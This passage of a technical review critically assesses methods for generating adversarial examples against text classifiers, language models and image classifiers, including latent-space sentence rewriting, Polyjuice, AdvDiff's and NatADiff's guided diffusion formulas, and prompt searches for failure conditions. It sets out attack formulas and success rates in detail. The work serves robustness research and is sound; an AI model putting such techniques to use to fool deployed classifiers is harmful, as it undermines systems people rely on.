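The decoder learned from 570,000 pairs of English sentences, so its output tends to be grammatical, but nothing in the formula makes it keep the original words or meaning. Small moves from "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar", but also "A man is playing with an elephant". Because the latent space is continuous and words are discrete, any step that changes the output, however small, replaces at least one word, and a single replacement can change what the sentence describes. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of the method turning "two friends waiting for a family together" into "the two workers are married".

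The target models were textual entailment classifiers, which decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Zhao and colleagues kept the premise unchanged and rewrote the hypothesis. They measured latent distances over 1,260 test sentences, then had people rate rewrites for 20 sentence pairs, with four responses to each question.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Mean latent distance | Share of sentences on which it needed the largest change | Rewrites rated grammatical | Rewrites rated similar to the original |
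|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% | not rated | not rated |
| LSTM, which reads words in order | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| TreeLSTM, which also uses the parse | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% | 0.78 | 0.58 |

As with digits, more accurate classifiers needed larger changes, and people rated the results lower. The pilot was small, and participants were asked about similarity, a question that Morris and colleagues later criticised, but not about the label. This is a serious gap for entailment, because changing "sitting" to "standing" can turn an entailed sentence into a contradicted one.

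### One rewrite, labelled by hand

Readers can supply some of the missing labels from the examples that Zhao and colleagues printed. One premise is "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling." The original hypothesis, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it, because a man who is grilling isn't out walking his dog. To fool the classifier that averages word vectors, the search replaced the hypothesis with "The man is walking by the dog", and the classifier labeled the new pair "entailment".

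Entailment would be correct only if the premise guaranteed that the man is walking and that there is a dog, and it mentions neither. If both sentences describe the same man at the same moment, he is at the grill, so contradiction is still the best label. A lenient reader might imagine him stepping past a dog with the tongs in his hand and choose neutral. Neither reading supports entailment, so the classifier is wrong even though people might disagree about the correct label.

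The classifier probably failed because it averages word vectors, which ignores word order. The only changes it could detect were the loss of "his" and the addition of "by" and "the", and none of these words has anything to do with grilling. The failure is real, but it adds little to the accuracy figure, which already shows that the classifier gets 38 percent of ordinary test pairs wrong.

For the same premise, the search produced "The person is walking a dog" for the LSTM. The LSTM also labelled it "entailment", which was wrong for the same reason. It is less clear that the TreeLSTM made a mistake. Its sentence was "A man is winning a race", which it labelled "neutral". That label is defensible because "a man" needn't be the man at the grill, and the premise doesn't rule out a race somewhere else.

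In another example, the premise has a man walking among large trees, and the hypothesis changes from "The man is lost in the woods" to "The man is lost in a bed". The TreeLSTM's prediction changed from neutral to contradiction, which looks correct. Zhao and colleagues counted both examples as adversarial because the prediction had changed. Two examples are weak evidence about the rest, but they fit the pilot ratings, in which the rewrites aimed at the TreeLSTM differed most from the originals.

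### Translation errors that need no class label

Zhao and colleagues also tested Google Translate, as it ran on 15 October 2017. The labelling problem doesn't arise there, because a translation has no class. Instead, they wrote a "probing function", which checks an English sentence and its German translation for a chosen property. One looked for English sentences that had two verbs but only one in translation. The search started from a sentence whose translation kept both verbs, and rewrote it until the translation lost one.

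In one case, the search started from "People sitting in a dim restaurant eating" and found "People sitting in a living room eating", which the system translated as "Leute, die in einem Wohnzimmeressen sitzen". The system joined the verb "essen" (to eat) to the word for living room, so the people are sitting in something like a living-room meal. In another case, it translated "A man walking down a street playing" into the German for "a man playing along a street", omitting the walking.

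This is better evidence than the entailment results. The function compares each translation with its own source sentence, so it doesn't matter that the rewritten sentence means something different from the original. Anyone who reads both languages can confirm the error. People also ordinarily write sentences with two such verbs, so the system would receive this kind of input.

Zhao and colleagues suggested that the system often dropped English words ending in "-ing", but they gave examples and no rate. Some of their source sentences were odd English, such as "A man is laughing walking down the ground", and the translation of the restaurant sentence was already faulty, with "dim" left in English. They could have measured how often the system made the mistake by writing a few hundred ordinary two-verb sentences by hand and counting the verbs missing from the translations.

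A second probing function was used to find sentences that introduced the German word "stehen" (to stand) into the translation. It found some, but the translations were correct. Zhao and colleagues accepted that these cases exposed no weakness and suggested using them to help people learn a language.

### Controlling what changes

Later methods put tighter limits on what the generator may alter. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019), in *T3*, left the original text intact and added a generated sentence to it. Their autoencoder follows the sentence's parse tree. The encoder combines word vectors from the leaves up to the root, and the decoder writes words from the root down the same tree, which helps to preserve the grammar. With z as the code of a starting sentence, the search looks for a change z* that minimises

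‖z*‖ + c · f(z + z*),

where f falls as the target model approaches the wrong answer the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack. Choosing a word blocks the gradient, so during the search the decoder outputs a weighted blend of words, which sharpens step by step towards a single choice. In one example, adding a sentence about "chickens and chickens walking around" to a scathing restaurant review moved the predicted rating from the lowest to the highest.

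T3 can change the vector at the root, which rewrites the whole sentence, or the vectors at the leaves, which amounts to swapping words. In the sentiment task, people judged the whole-sentence version to be better quality 65.67 percent of the time. But it was the weaker attack, leaving BERT with 36.3 percent accuracy, compared with 0.7 percent for the word version. People's own accuracy on the reviews fell from 95 to 82 percent with both versions, so the better writing did not help preserve the label.

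Wang and colleagues described people as barely affected, but people's error rate rose from 5 to 18 percent, even though the text still contained the full original review. The researchers suggest that the added length and noise from combining people's answers may explain part of the rise.

Whole-sentence methods also show no clear advantage in *Adversarial GLUE*. Those it tests include T3 and SCPN, a model that paraphrases a sentence to fit a given grammatical pattern. Filtering removed an average of 93 percent of the successful examples across the five tasks, both for these two methods and for five word-level attacks. These percentages include examples dropped because they didn't transfer, so they don't measure validity alone.

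CAT-Gen instead changes an attribute that shouldn't affect the label, which for Amazon reviews is the product category. The generator learns to rewrite a review for another category, and the attack tries every category and keeps the one on which the sentiment classifier does worst. A positive review of a knife became one that begins "amazing case", and the classifier labeled it negative. But the generator had also added an ungrammatical complaint, "only problem because", where the original explained why the reviewer had switched knives.

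Wang and colleagues assumed that the sentiment stayed the same and reported no human check of it. A retrained copy of the classifier got 49.3 percent of CAT-Gen's examples right, compared with 84.7 percent of TextFooler's, and they take this better transfer as a sign that their attacks are more natural and meaningful. But accuracy would also be low if CAT-Gen had changed the sentiment of the reviews.

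Another of their experiments suggests that the rewritten reviews still carry traces of the original sentiment. After training on some of the failures with their original labels, the classifier got 92.5 percent of the held-out failures right. The traces might be ordinary words of praise or patterns in this generator's output that a human reader wouldn't notice.

### Labelling every new sentence

Text meant to fool a model is inherently hard to label correctly, as *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) notes, and this is a problem for all these methods. A second model can't safely label the text, since it may make the same mistake as the first. In *Polyjuice* (2021), Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues had people label it instead. Their generator is GPT-2, an early large language model, further trained on pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can also add a control code, such as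 "negation" or "insert", and mark where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids" or a sentence saying that it is great for no one.

Crowd workers then labelled each output from scratch and rejected any that weren't fluent. To build a test set, Wu and colleagues kept only the sentences whose label differed from the original's. The best publicly available classifiers did much worse on these than on the sentences they came from:

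| Task | Accuracy on original sentences | Accuracy on Polyjuice sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 93.8% | 84.9% |
| Entailment | 91.6% | 72.3% |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5% | 75.3% |

Polyjuice generates sentences without using the target model or searching for failures, so a hidden pattern tuned to one classifier can't explain the errors. Labels carried over from the original sentences can't explain them either. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from sentences that are hard for people too, but test sets that experts wrote by hand for the same purpose lowered accuracy by a comparable 9.8 points on average. Among the methods for text classifiers described here, Polyjuice gives the strongest evidence of real mistakes.

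The generator still makes errors. In a separate check, people rated between 76 and 86 percent of Polyjuice's sentences as likely to come from a native speaker, depending on the task. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some outputs still contained placeholder words from the template, which were deleted before anyone rated the sentences. A classifier that mislabelled a sentence because of such a placeholder would be reacting to the generator's error.

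### Rewriting longer passages

Recent generators replace much more of the text. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, kept the first half of each text and had GPT-2 write a new second half. Four people judged 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. Their labelling accuracy fell from 84 to 82 percent on one dataset and from 97 to 94 percent on the other, differences small enough to be due to chance. They also found the altered texts slightly more natural than the originals, which were mostly informal online writing. Meaning was less well preserved, with average ratings of 3.84 and 3.82 out of 5. These are higher than the ratings Morris and colleagues recorded for word swaps, though the texts and question wording differ. They are still below the pass mark of 4 that Morris and colleagues set.

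Na and colleagues used automatic measures to compare their generated texts with token-edited ones. One measure was perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability. The generated texts averaged 26, compared with 194 for a synonym attack called PWWS and 1,281 for BERT-Attack. They also had slightly fewer grammatical errors than the originals, while both other attacks added errors. But they were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.75, compared with 0.78 for BERT-Attack and 0.85 for PWWS. The four judges were not asked to label the token-edited texts, so the study shows that generation produces better sentences but not that it preserves more labels.

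Automatic similarity scores can also be badly wrong. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite whole messages, which fooled two large language models far more often than small edits did. But when they read the results, they found that many of the successful rewrites from one version of the method were short fragments of the original, which the automatic check had still scored as highly similar.

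## Do diffusion models guided by a classifier produce natural failures?

Diffusion models produce far more convincing photographs than the GANs used in the early searches. The simplest diffusion attack adds the target model's gradient at each denoising step. Collins and colleagues argue that this produces an ordinary generated image with a small noise attack hidden in it, and their measurements largely support this. Their alternative, NatADiff, produces failures that many other models share, but some of those failures probably come from the generator, and others may come from pictures that show two classes at once.

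### From noise to an image

The process that adds noise to training images has a simple formula. Let x₀ be a training image and ε a grid of random numbers, one for each pixel value. The noisy version at noise level t is

x_t = α(t) · x₀ + β(t) · ε.

The highest noise level is T. A network ε_θ takes x_t and t and learns to predict ε. Rearranging the formula then gives an estimate of the clean image:

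x̂₀ = (x_t − β(t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / α(t).

At high noise levels this estimate is poor, because many different images could have produced the same noisy one, and the guess with the smallest squared error is a blurry average of them. The model therefore removes only a little noise, predicts again from the slightly cleaner image, and repeats, typically for 200 to 1,000 steps. Early steps determine the layout, and later steps add fine detail.

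The predicted noise also gives the score, ∇ log p(x_t), where p(x_t) is the probability density of images at noise level t. A small change to the pixels in the direction of the score makes the image more probable. For a well-trained network, the score equals −ε_θ(x_t, t) / β(t), so removing predicted noise moves the image towards more probable ones.

Scores make it easy to ask for a particular class y, because Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

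∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t).

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right, and a classifier can supply the second. Dhariwal and Nichol introduced this method, classifier guidance, to large-scale image generation in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), using a classifier they had trained on noisy images. They had to multiply the classifier's gradient by a constant greater than 1. The classifier then gave the intended class a probability of nearly 100 percent.

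Many later generators don't need a separate classifier. One network learns to predict the noise both with and without a label, and the difference between the two predictions gives the direction towards the class. Classifier-free guidance exaggerates this difference to produce clearer examples of the class. An attacker can use it to generate an image of the true class while the target model's gradient pushes the image towards a wrong classification.

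### AdvDiff's formula

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add one correction after each ordinary denoising step:

x*_{t−1} = x_{t−1} + s · σ_t² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x_{t−1}).

Here x_{t−1} is the image after an ordinary step towards the true class, and x*_{t−1} is the corrected image that goes into the next step. The term p_f(y_a | x_{t−1}) is the target model's confidence in y_a, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The gradient gives the direction of pixel change that raises the logarithm of that confidence fastest. The factor σ_t² is the variance of the random noise in the step, and s is a strength the attacker sets, 0.7 for photographs.

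The variance, σ_t², appears because an ordinary step draws the next image from a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose that near the centre of this distribution the logarithm of the target model's confidence has a constant gradient, g. Multiplying the distribution by that confidence gives another bell of the same width, with its centre moved by σ_t²g. Dai and colleagues conclude that their correction is consistent with the generator's normal process. Earlier diffusion attacks inserted the steps of an ordinary noise attack, which lowered image quality.

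AdvDiff also adjusts the noise from which the image started. Once it has a finished image x₀, it changes the starting noise x_T to

x_T + a · σ̄_T² · ∇ log p_f(y_a | x₀),

where a is a second strength setting, σ̄_T² is the variance of the noise at level T, and the gradient is with respect to the finished image. It then generates the image again, for five rounds with photographs and ten with digits, and keeps a result if the target model labels it y_a.

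Neither formula guarantees that the target model is wrong. The method searches for an image that is a y according to the generator and a y_a according to the target model. An ambiguous image, or one that shows both classes, can meet both conditions.

AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50, a common photograph classifier, in 99.8 percent of attempts. Against an adversarially trained classifier it succeeded 92.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.2 percent for AutoAttack, a strong noise attack. Dai and colleagues had people check the labels only for digits. Twenty participants looked at five digits of each class and marked any that had turned into another digit. They marked 102 of 1,000 for AdvDiff and 425 of 1,000 for a version of Song and colleagues' GAN attack. An error rate of about a tenth would not overturn the result on digits, but Dai and colleagues report no comparable figure for photographs.

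When Dai and colleagues retrained a digit classifier on 1,000 AdvDiff images per class, its accuracy against new AdvDiff attacks rose from 7.9 to about 32 percent. They attribute the limited gain to the endless supply of starting noise the attack can draw on.

### The hidden perturbation

Collins and colleagues print examples generated with and without AdvDiff's kind of guidance to show how little it changes an image, but they give no average size for the difference. Dai and colleagues' own paper is consistent with this objection. It describes the method's changes as "imperceptible perturbations", and the guided photographs scored 0.96 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. The similarity scores may be unreliable, though, because AutoAttack's images scored only 0.21, which is implausibly low for noise of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.

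An appendix to NatADiff provides better evidence by testing defences. Disturbing an image should undo an attack that relies on finely tuned noise, but not a mistake about the image's visible content. Collins and colleagues averaged ResNet-50's answers over cropped, rotated and grey versions of each image. On guided images aimed at a random wrong class, this lowered its error rate from 99.6 to 35.2 percent. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, lowered the rate to 35.0 percent. When the guidance aimed at a class similar to the true one, the error rate fell from 99.9 percent to 65.8 percent with averaging and to 42.4 percent with DiffPure. In both cases, more than half of ResNet-50's failures therefore depended on details that DiffPure removed.

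Timing may partly explain why the images are nearly identical. Collins and colleagues applied plain guidance only during the last 200 of 1,000 noise levels, when little more than fine detail can change. Starting earlier may not help, though. Dai and colleagues found that guidance is ineffective in the early steps because the target model can't classify very noisy images.

### Why ordinary classifiers steer badly

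Dhariwal and Nichol's guiding classifier had learned from noisy images, whereas a target model has usually learned only from clean ones. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, proved a result that shows why this matters. Take any loss that lies between 0 and C, and average it over random noise of standard deviation σ. The average can't change faster than

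C · √(2/π) / σ

per unit of change in the image. A classifier trained on noisy images approximates such an average, so a tiny change to the pixels can't alter its loss much. A classifier trained on clean images has no such limit. The quickest way to raise its confidence is often a faint pattern, not a visible feature of the class.

Shen and colleagues showed the difference without a diffusion model by starting from a random background and following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps. The noise-trained classifier's gradients produced an image resembling the intended bird, a cock or a goldfinch, while those of a standard ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. In another experiment, they used ResNet-50 to guide a diffusion model towards an indigo bird. The classifier's loss fell to a low level even in a run that failed to produce the bird, the kind of failure Collins and colleagues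 describe.

Collins and colleagues also cite *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024), but its experiment shows only that the gradients of a classifier trained on clean pictures were unstable, not that they hid an attack in the picture. The experiment used artificial pictures of four kinds of sports ball on a white background, and two classifiers of the same design, one trained on clean pictures and the other on noisy ones. The clean-trained classifier's guidance changed direction almost at random from one step to the next. That classifier assigned the intended class to only 15.63 percent of the 64 finished pictures it had guided, compared with 96.88 percent for the noise-trained one. Guessing among four classes would give 25 percent, so the guidance had not fooled even the classifier that supplied it.

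Vaeth and colleagues then gave the clean-trained classifier the estimated clean image x̂₀ instead of the noisy one, and smoothed its gradient across steps. Its success rate rose to 85.94 percent, and the measured image quality also improved. Unstable guidance can therefore be fixed, but a stable gradient can still lead to a hidden perturbation if a faint pattern is the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction.

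Collins and colleagues hypothesise that guided diffusion usually stops at a misclassified image very close to a realistic one. The diffusion model moves the image towards realistic ones, while the target model's gradient moves it towards the nearest image that the target model mislabels. Noise attacks have shown that most realistic images have a mislabelled image very close by, so the process tends not to go further. The defence tests are the best evidence for this hypothesis.

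### NatADiff's remedy

NatADiff makes the hidden perturbation harder to use. At each guided step it computes the estimate x̂₀, applies several transformations T₁, …, T_k to it, and averages the target model's raw class scores, h, over the results:

h̄ = (1/k) · Σᵢ h(Tᵢ(x̂₀)).

The guidance is the gradient of the wrong class's log probability under h̄, scaled to length 1. Because h̄ averages over changes such as crops and rotations, which visible features survive, a faint pattern that depends on one exact arrangement of pixels contributes little. Shen and colleagues had proposed similar averaging so that guided models would generate the requested class properly.

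The next change comes from an idea about real errors. Collins and colleagues looked at photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong and found that its gradient often concentrated on objects or surroundings that go with the wrong class. In one, ResNet-50 labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough. To produce such cues deliberately, NatADiff steers partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "toilet paper and tiger" for a tiger that the target model should call toilet paper. It replaces the generator's predicted noise with

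ε_θ(x_t, t) + (1 − μ) · ω · v_y + μ · ρ · v_both.

Here v_y is the change in the prediction when the prompt names the true class, and v_both is the change when it names both classes. The strengths ω and ρ were both 7.5, and μ, the share given to the overlap, was 0.2.

This steering can make an image unrealistic. Between noise levels 800 and 500, NatADiff therefore puts back the noise it has just removed and repeats the step, making five passes in total, to give the generator a chance to repair the image.

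The attacker can choose the wrong class at random or pick the one whose name is most similar to the true class. CLIP, a model that represents text and images as vectors in a shared space, measures the similarity. If the target model doesn't give the chosen wrong answer, NatADiff tries again with stronger guidance, up to five attempts in all. Generating an image takes about 103 seconds, compared with 13.5 seconds for plain guidance.

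### Results on nine classifiers

In the main experiment, the gradient of ResNet-50, the surrogate model, guided the search. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 NatADiff images in each setting with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and tested them on ResNet-50 and eight other classifiers. They counted any wrong label as a success, even when the attack targeted a particular class. Because ResNet-50 raises every average, the table also gives the mean for the other eight, calculated from the published figures. All figures are error rates in percent.

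| Images | ResNet-50 | All nine models | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 18.4 | 8.2 |
| Plain guidance, random wrong class | 99.6 | 39.0 | 31.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar wrong class | 99.9 | 45.7 | 38.9 |
| NatADiff, random wrong class | 96.9 | 56.8 | 51.8 |
| NatADiff, similar wrong class | 99.3 | 68.2 | 64.3 |

AutoAttack fooled ResNet-50 every time and hardly affected the others. NatADiff's images caused errors in most of them, including two adversarially trained classifiers, although the large transformer ViT-H classified more than half correctly. A smaller experiment on pet breeds gave the same ordering. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and similar breeds as the wrong classes, the two other classifiers made errors on 37.3 and 35.7 percent of NatADiff's images, compared with 19.5 and 16.8 percent of those made with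 plain guidance.

NatADiff's failures also survived the defences better. After cropping, rotation and conversion to grey, ResNet-50 still misclassified 85.7 percent of the images aimed at random classes and 96.6 percent of those aimed at similar classes, partly because the search had already averaged over transformations. DiffPure, a more independent test, lowered the two rates to 56.3 and 71.3 percent, so some of NatADiff's success on its own surrogate still depended on fragile detail. On the other eight models, DiffPure lowered the average error for images aimed at similar classes only from 64.3 to 59.2 percent. Fragile detail therefore explains little of the shared failure.

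### Errors that guidance may not have caused

Plain guidance and NatADiff start from noise and a prompt, not photographs, so the unaltered photographs are a poor baseline for these attacks. The relevant baseline is how often the nine classifiers mislabel images that Stable Diffusion generates without adversarial guidance. Collins and colleagues don't report that figure, even in the appendices.

Their other results suggest that it is large. Plain guidance towards a random class caused an average error rate of 31 to 35 percent on the eight models that didn't supply the gradient, whether the surrogate was ResNet-50, another convolutional network called Inception-v3, or ViT-H. Such similar rates from three different networks would be surprising if guidance caused those errors. ResNet-50's own error rate also stopped near 35 percent after both defences disrupted the attack on random classes.

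An experiment on guidance strength supports the same conclusion. With NatADiff's guidance at its weakest setting, ResNet-50 mislabelled 38 percent of 50 images generated with its own gradient, while the other models mislabelled between 26 and 38 percent. When ViT-H supplied the gradient, it mislabelled 30 percent, and the other models mislabelled between 24 and 34 percent. Every model got many of the images wrong, and the model that supplied the gradient was hardly more vulnerable than the rest.

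The simplest explanation is that about three in ten of these images would have been mislabelled without any attack. The prompt for the true class was only its name, and names can be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class called "crane" for the bird and another for the machine. Even an unambiguous name may lead Stable Diffusion to draw a scene unlike the photographs the classifiers were trained on. If the estimate is right, plain guidance towards random classes barely raised the error of models other than its surrogate, and NatADiff's best setting raised their error by roughly 30 percentage points, not the 59 obtained by using photographs as the baseline. Running the same prompts without the attack would measure the unguided error rate, which could then be used to correct the results.

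### Pictures with two right answers

NatADiff's overlap prompt raises a separate problem. If someone asks a generator for "toilet paper and tiger" and it draws both, a classifier that answers "toilet paper" is incomplete but not clearly wrong. When Collins and colleagues raised μ from 0 to 0.5, the average error over nine models rose from 52.1 to 69.5 percent for randomly chosen wrong classes. But at high values, some images contained both objects and others showed the wrong class instead of the true one, so the higher error rate was not a sign of a better attack. They chose 0.2 after inspecting the images and finding neither problem at that setting.

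Twenty-two participants judged whether each of 60 randomly selected NatADiff images contained the true class, the wrong class or neither. They chose the true class 91 percent of the time, the wrong class 7 percent and neither 2 percent. Of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the study used 148 that Collins and colleagues considered easy to recognise.

This is good evidence that most images in those classes still showed the intended object, since a 9 percent loss of labels can't account for error rates above 50 percent. But the study didn't let participants answer "both". A participant who saw a tiger beside a roll of toilet paper would probably have chosen the tiger, and the picture would have counted as a clear failure of the target model. Asking about each class separately would have shown how many pictures had two defensible labels.

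Failures are harder to judge when the wrong class resembles the intended one. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can produce subtle confusions, for example between dog breeds. If the generator draws a breed inaccurately, a classifier that names a similar breed may be describing the picture correctly. Untrained people often can't tell whether it is, which is why the study avoided most of the difficult classes. The 68.2 percent figure covers all 1,000 classes, so its validity is less certain than the study's 91 percent suggests.

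Collins and colleagues also plotted the images using ResNet-50's internal features. NatADiff's images formed clusters between real photographs of the true and wrong classes, which they take as support for their claim that the method steers towards the overlap between the classes. But ResNet-50 had guided the search, and any image designed to change its prediction from one class to another is likely to have features between those of the two classes. Features from a classifier not used in the attack would be a better test.

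Collins and colleagues removed NatADiff's components one at a time, and the results suggest that the overlap prompt is not the main source of its advantage. For random wrong classes, plain guidance gave an average error of 39.0 percent across the nine models. NatADiff without the prompt reached 52.1 percent, and adding the prompt at its normal strength raised this to 56.8. Removing only the averaging over transformations lowered the error to 48.7 percent. NatADiff also starts its guidance earlier than plain guidance did, at noise level 700 instead of 200, and no experiment isolates the effect of this difference.

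### Distance from real errors, and artefacts

Collins and colleagues compared their images with known errors from ImageNet-A, the set of real photographs. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their average features and how those features vary. A lower value means the sets are more alike.

For random wrong classes, NatADiff reduced the distance to known errors from 92.4 with plain guidance to 77.3. For similar wrong classes, which gave the highest error rates in this experiment, the distance rose slightly, from 92.7 to 95.9. The setting with the most shared failures was therefore not the closest to known errors. Most of the improvement with random classes did not come from the overlap prompt, because the distance was already 78.9 without it.

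DiffAttack, a method that makes small changes to a photograph through a diffusion model, came slightly closer to ImageNet-A, at 76.8. Collins and colleagues attribute this to the source photographs already being close to ImageNet-A, but that doesn't fit the distance of 94.7 their own table gives for those photographs. The distance depends on the style and content of a whole set of images, and an attack can change either without reproducing what makes classifiers fail on real photographs.

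Generator artefacts also raise error rates, and Collins and colleagues conclude that they inflated the success rate in one setting. When ViT-H was the surrogate and the wrong class was random, the average error over nine models reached 73.2 percent, the highest in the comparison. The images were visibly poor, and their distance from ordinary ImageNet photographs was 88.0, compared with 66.5 when ResNet-50 was the surrogate. Collins and colleagues argue that the generator had difficulty satisfying a strong classifier while drawing two unrelated classes.

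Collins and colleagues describe the problem as confined to that setting, but it may be a matter of degree. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and random wrong classes, images from plain guidance had a distance of 48.9 from ordinary photographs, well below the 66.5 for NatADiff's images. Collins and colleagues also note that averaging over transformations seems to add slightly more artefacts. Using wrong classes similar to the true one avoids most of this loss of quality, with a distance of 51.4, but brings back the uncertainty about labels.

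### Other ways to steer a diffusion model

*SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the vector that represents the class word in Stable Diffusion's prompt, rather than the denoising steps. It uses the target model's gradient to choose the change, and a penalty keeps the vector near its original value. The label is reliable only if a slightly altered vector for "tiger" still produces a tiger. A small change to a word vector doesn't guarantee this, just as a small move in a GAN's latent space doesn't.

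Later work has focused on making such searches succeed more often. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* carries part of each update into the next, which is called momentum. It reports a misclassification rate of 79 percent and describes this as a 35 percent improvement on the previous best method. *VENOM* (2025) adds momentum to the guidance during denoising and adapts when the guidance applies. It aims to ease the trade-off between success rate and image quality in earlier diffusion attacks.

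The content-based attack of Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) starts from a labelled photograph. It finds a latent representation from which Stable Diffusion can reproduce the photograph, then optimises that representation to fool the surrogate. The resulting image is given the photograph's label, and the starting content limits how much the picture is likely to change. In Collins and colleagues' comparison, the attack fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, 78.8 percent of the time and the other eight models 49.6 percent of the time on average. The 5.7 percent error on unaltered photographs is a fairer baseline here, although reconstructing a photograph can also introduce errors. The comparison included no human labels for these images, so it doesn't show how many had changed class.

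Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, use the same correction as AdvDiff at each step and also adjust the starting noise. They add an optional reference photograph. A saliency map, m, marks the parts of the photograph that most support the true class according to the target model, with values between 0 and 1. At each step the method blends a noisy copy of the photograph into the image:

x_{t−1} = (1 − m) · x̃_{t−1} + m · x^ref_{t−1},

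where x̃_{t−1} is the image after the adversarial correction. The marked parts stay close to the photograph, which should help people to recognise the true class. But the map comes from the model under attack, so if that model relies on the background, the method may preserve the background and not the object.

Huang and Tang checked their images only with automatic measures of quality and similarity, none of which shows what class a person would choose. Their images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.8 decibels, or a typical difference of about 7 brightness levels out of 255. Images from a standard noise attack in the same table scored 23.9 decibels, or about 16 levels. By this measure, an attack with no formal size limit changed its images less than a norm-bounded one did, which brings back the hidden-perturbation objection. Huang and Tang also give the target classifier the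 noisy image, although they explain elsewhere in the paper that a model trained on clean images behaves more normally on the estimate x̂₀.

ScoreAdv's images reportedly transferred better than AdvDiff's on average, but success rates from different papers are hard to compare. For AdvDiff images made with ResNet-50 and tested on Inception-v3, Dai and colleagues report a success rate of 14.9 percent, Collins and colleagues 35.0 percent, and Huang and Tang 47.2 percent. Each team used a different diffusion model. If the classifiers mislabel one diffusion model's ordinary images more often than another's, the same attack will appear to transfer better with the first model, even if the guidance adds nothing.

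## What is found by searching over prompts and image edits?

An attacker can vary the prompt given to an image generator instead of steering the pixels while a diffusion model generates them. For example, the attacker asks an image editor for "the same dog in heavy fog", runs the target model on the result, and uses the model's score to choose the next prompt. These searches have identified conditions, such as an orange minivan in snow, that also cause errors on real photographs. The newest search, Adversarial Scenario Attack, has very high success rates but lacks several of the checks that support the earlier findings.

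### Why vary a sentence?

A search over sentences uses only a score for each finished image, and it can change only the words. It has no gradient with which to build up a hidden pattern pixel by pixel, as guided diffusion does, though it may still find an image that happens to contain a misleading pattern.

A sentence also describes a whole group of images. Anyone can render it again with new random noise, apply it to another photograph, or look for real photographs that match it. Let y be a class, z a description such as "in heavy fog", and G(y, z) an image that a generator makes from both. The description makes failure more likely if

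P(f(G(y, z)) ≠ y) > P(f(G(y)) ≠ y).

The right-hand side is the failure rate on unguided samples of the class, the figure missing from the NatADiff experiments. The inequality alone doesn't show that fog makes the target model fail, because adding fog to the prompt may also make the generator draw the dog badly.

### Captions with a measured failure rate

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, prompted Imagen, a text-to-image model, with "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and collected the images that a ResNet-50 labelled "bee". They used a captioning model to describe those images and Imagen to generate new ones from the descriptions. They then measured how often the classifier failed on the new images, and shortened the description to the part that mattered for the failures. They counted a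 failure only when none of the classifier's top three labels was the true class or a close relative of it.

| True class and wrong answer | Description found | Rate of that answer without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, called a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, called a bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, called a chainlink fence | "it is in a net" | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

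The crayfish error became 3,721 times more common, yet more than 98 percent of the crayfish in nets still didn't receive the fence label. Measuring such low rates takes many images, including 9.1 million for the plain Persian cat prompt. Imagen's pictures were also easier to classify than real photographs. With the plain prompts, the classifier's overall failure rate was below 1 percent for all three classes, compared with 8 to 18 percent on ImageNet test photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the rate was lower because the generator produces more typical examples.

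At these rates, the generator's own mistakes could explain some of the apparent errors, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. When Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 of Imagen's images, 3.95 percent didn't show the requested class, and 1.45 percent showed something from a different family of objects. Imagen might therefore draw a bee when asked for a fly on a flower, and "bee" would then be the correct answer. But Wiles and colleagues also found that, with the same caption, a stronger classifier, ViT-B/8, answered "bee" for only 0.0027 percent of images. If most of the insects that ResNet-50 called bees had really been bees, the stronger model should have called many of them bees too.

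The descriptions also produced errors with images from sources other than Imagen. Adding the flower raised the number of flies labelled as bees from none to nine in 30 images from another generator, DALL·E 2, and from none to two in 30 photographs from Google Image Search. For crayfish in nets, the number labelled as fences rose from none to four in both sets. In a larger test, Wiles and colleagues collected up to 100 photographs for each prompt from 36 further class pairs, but the expected error appeared for only six pairs. In one of these, the classifiers called robins hummingbirds in 1.1 percent of ordinary photographs and 10.3 percent of those showing the bird in flight. They suggest that the other 30 pairs had too few photographs to reveal a rare error.

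Even if a description of a failure holds for real photographs, it doesn't show how often the model will fail in use, because an image generator can produce rare cases far more often than they occur in reality. About 9 percent of Imagen's crayfish pictures contained a blue crayfish, while Wiles and colleagues estimate that one real crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

### Combinations of conditions

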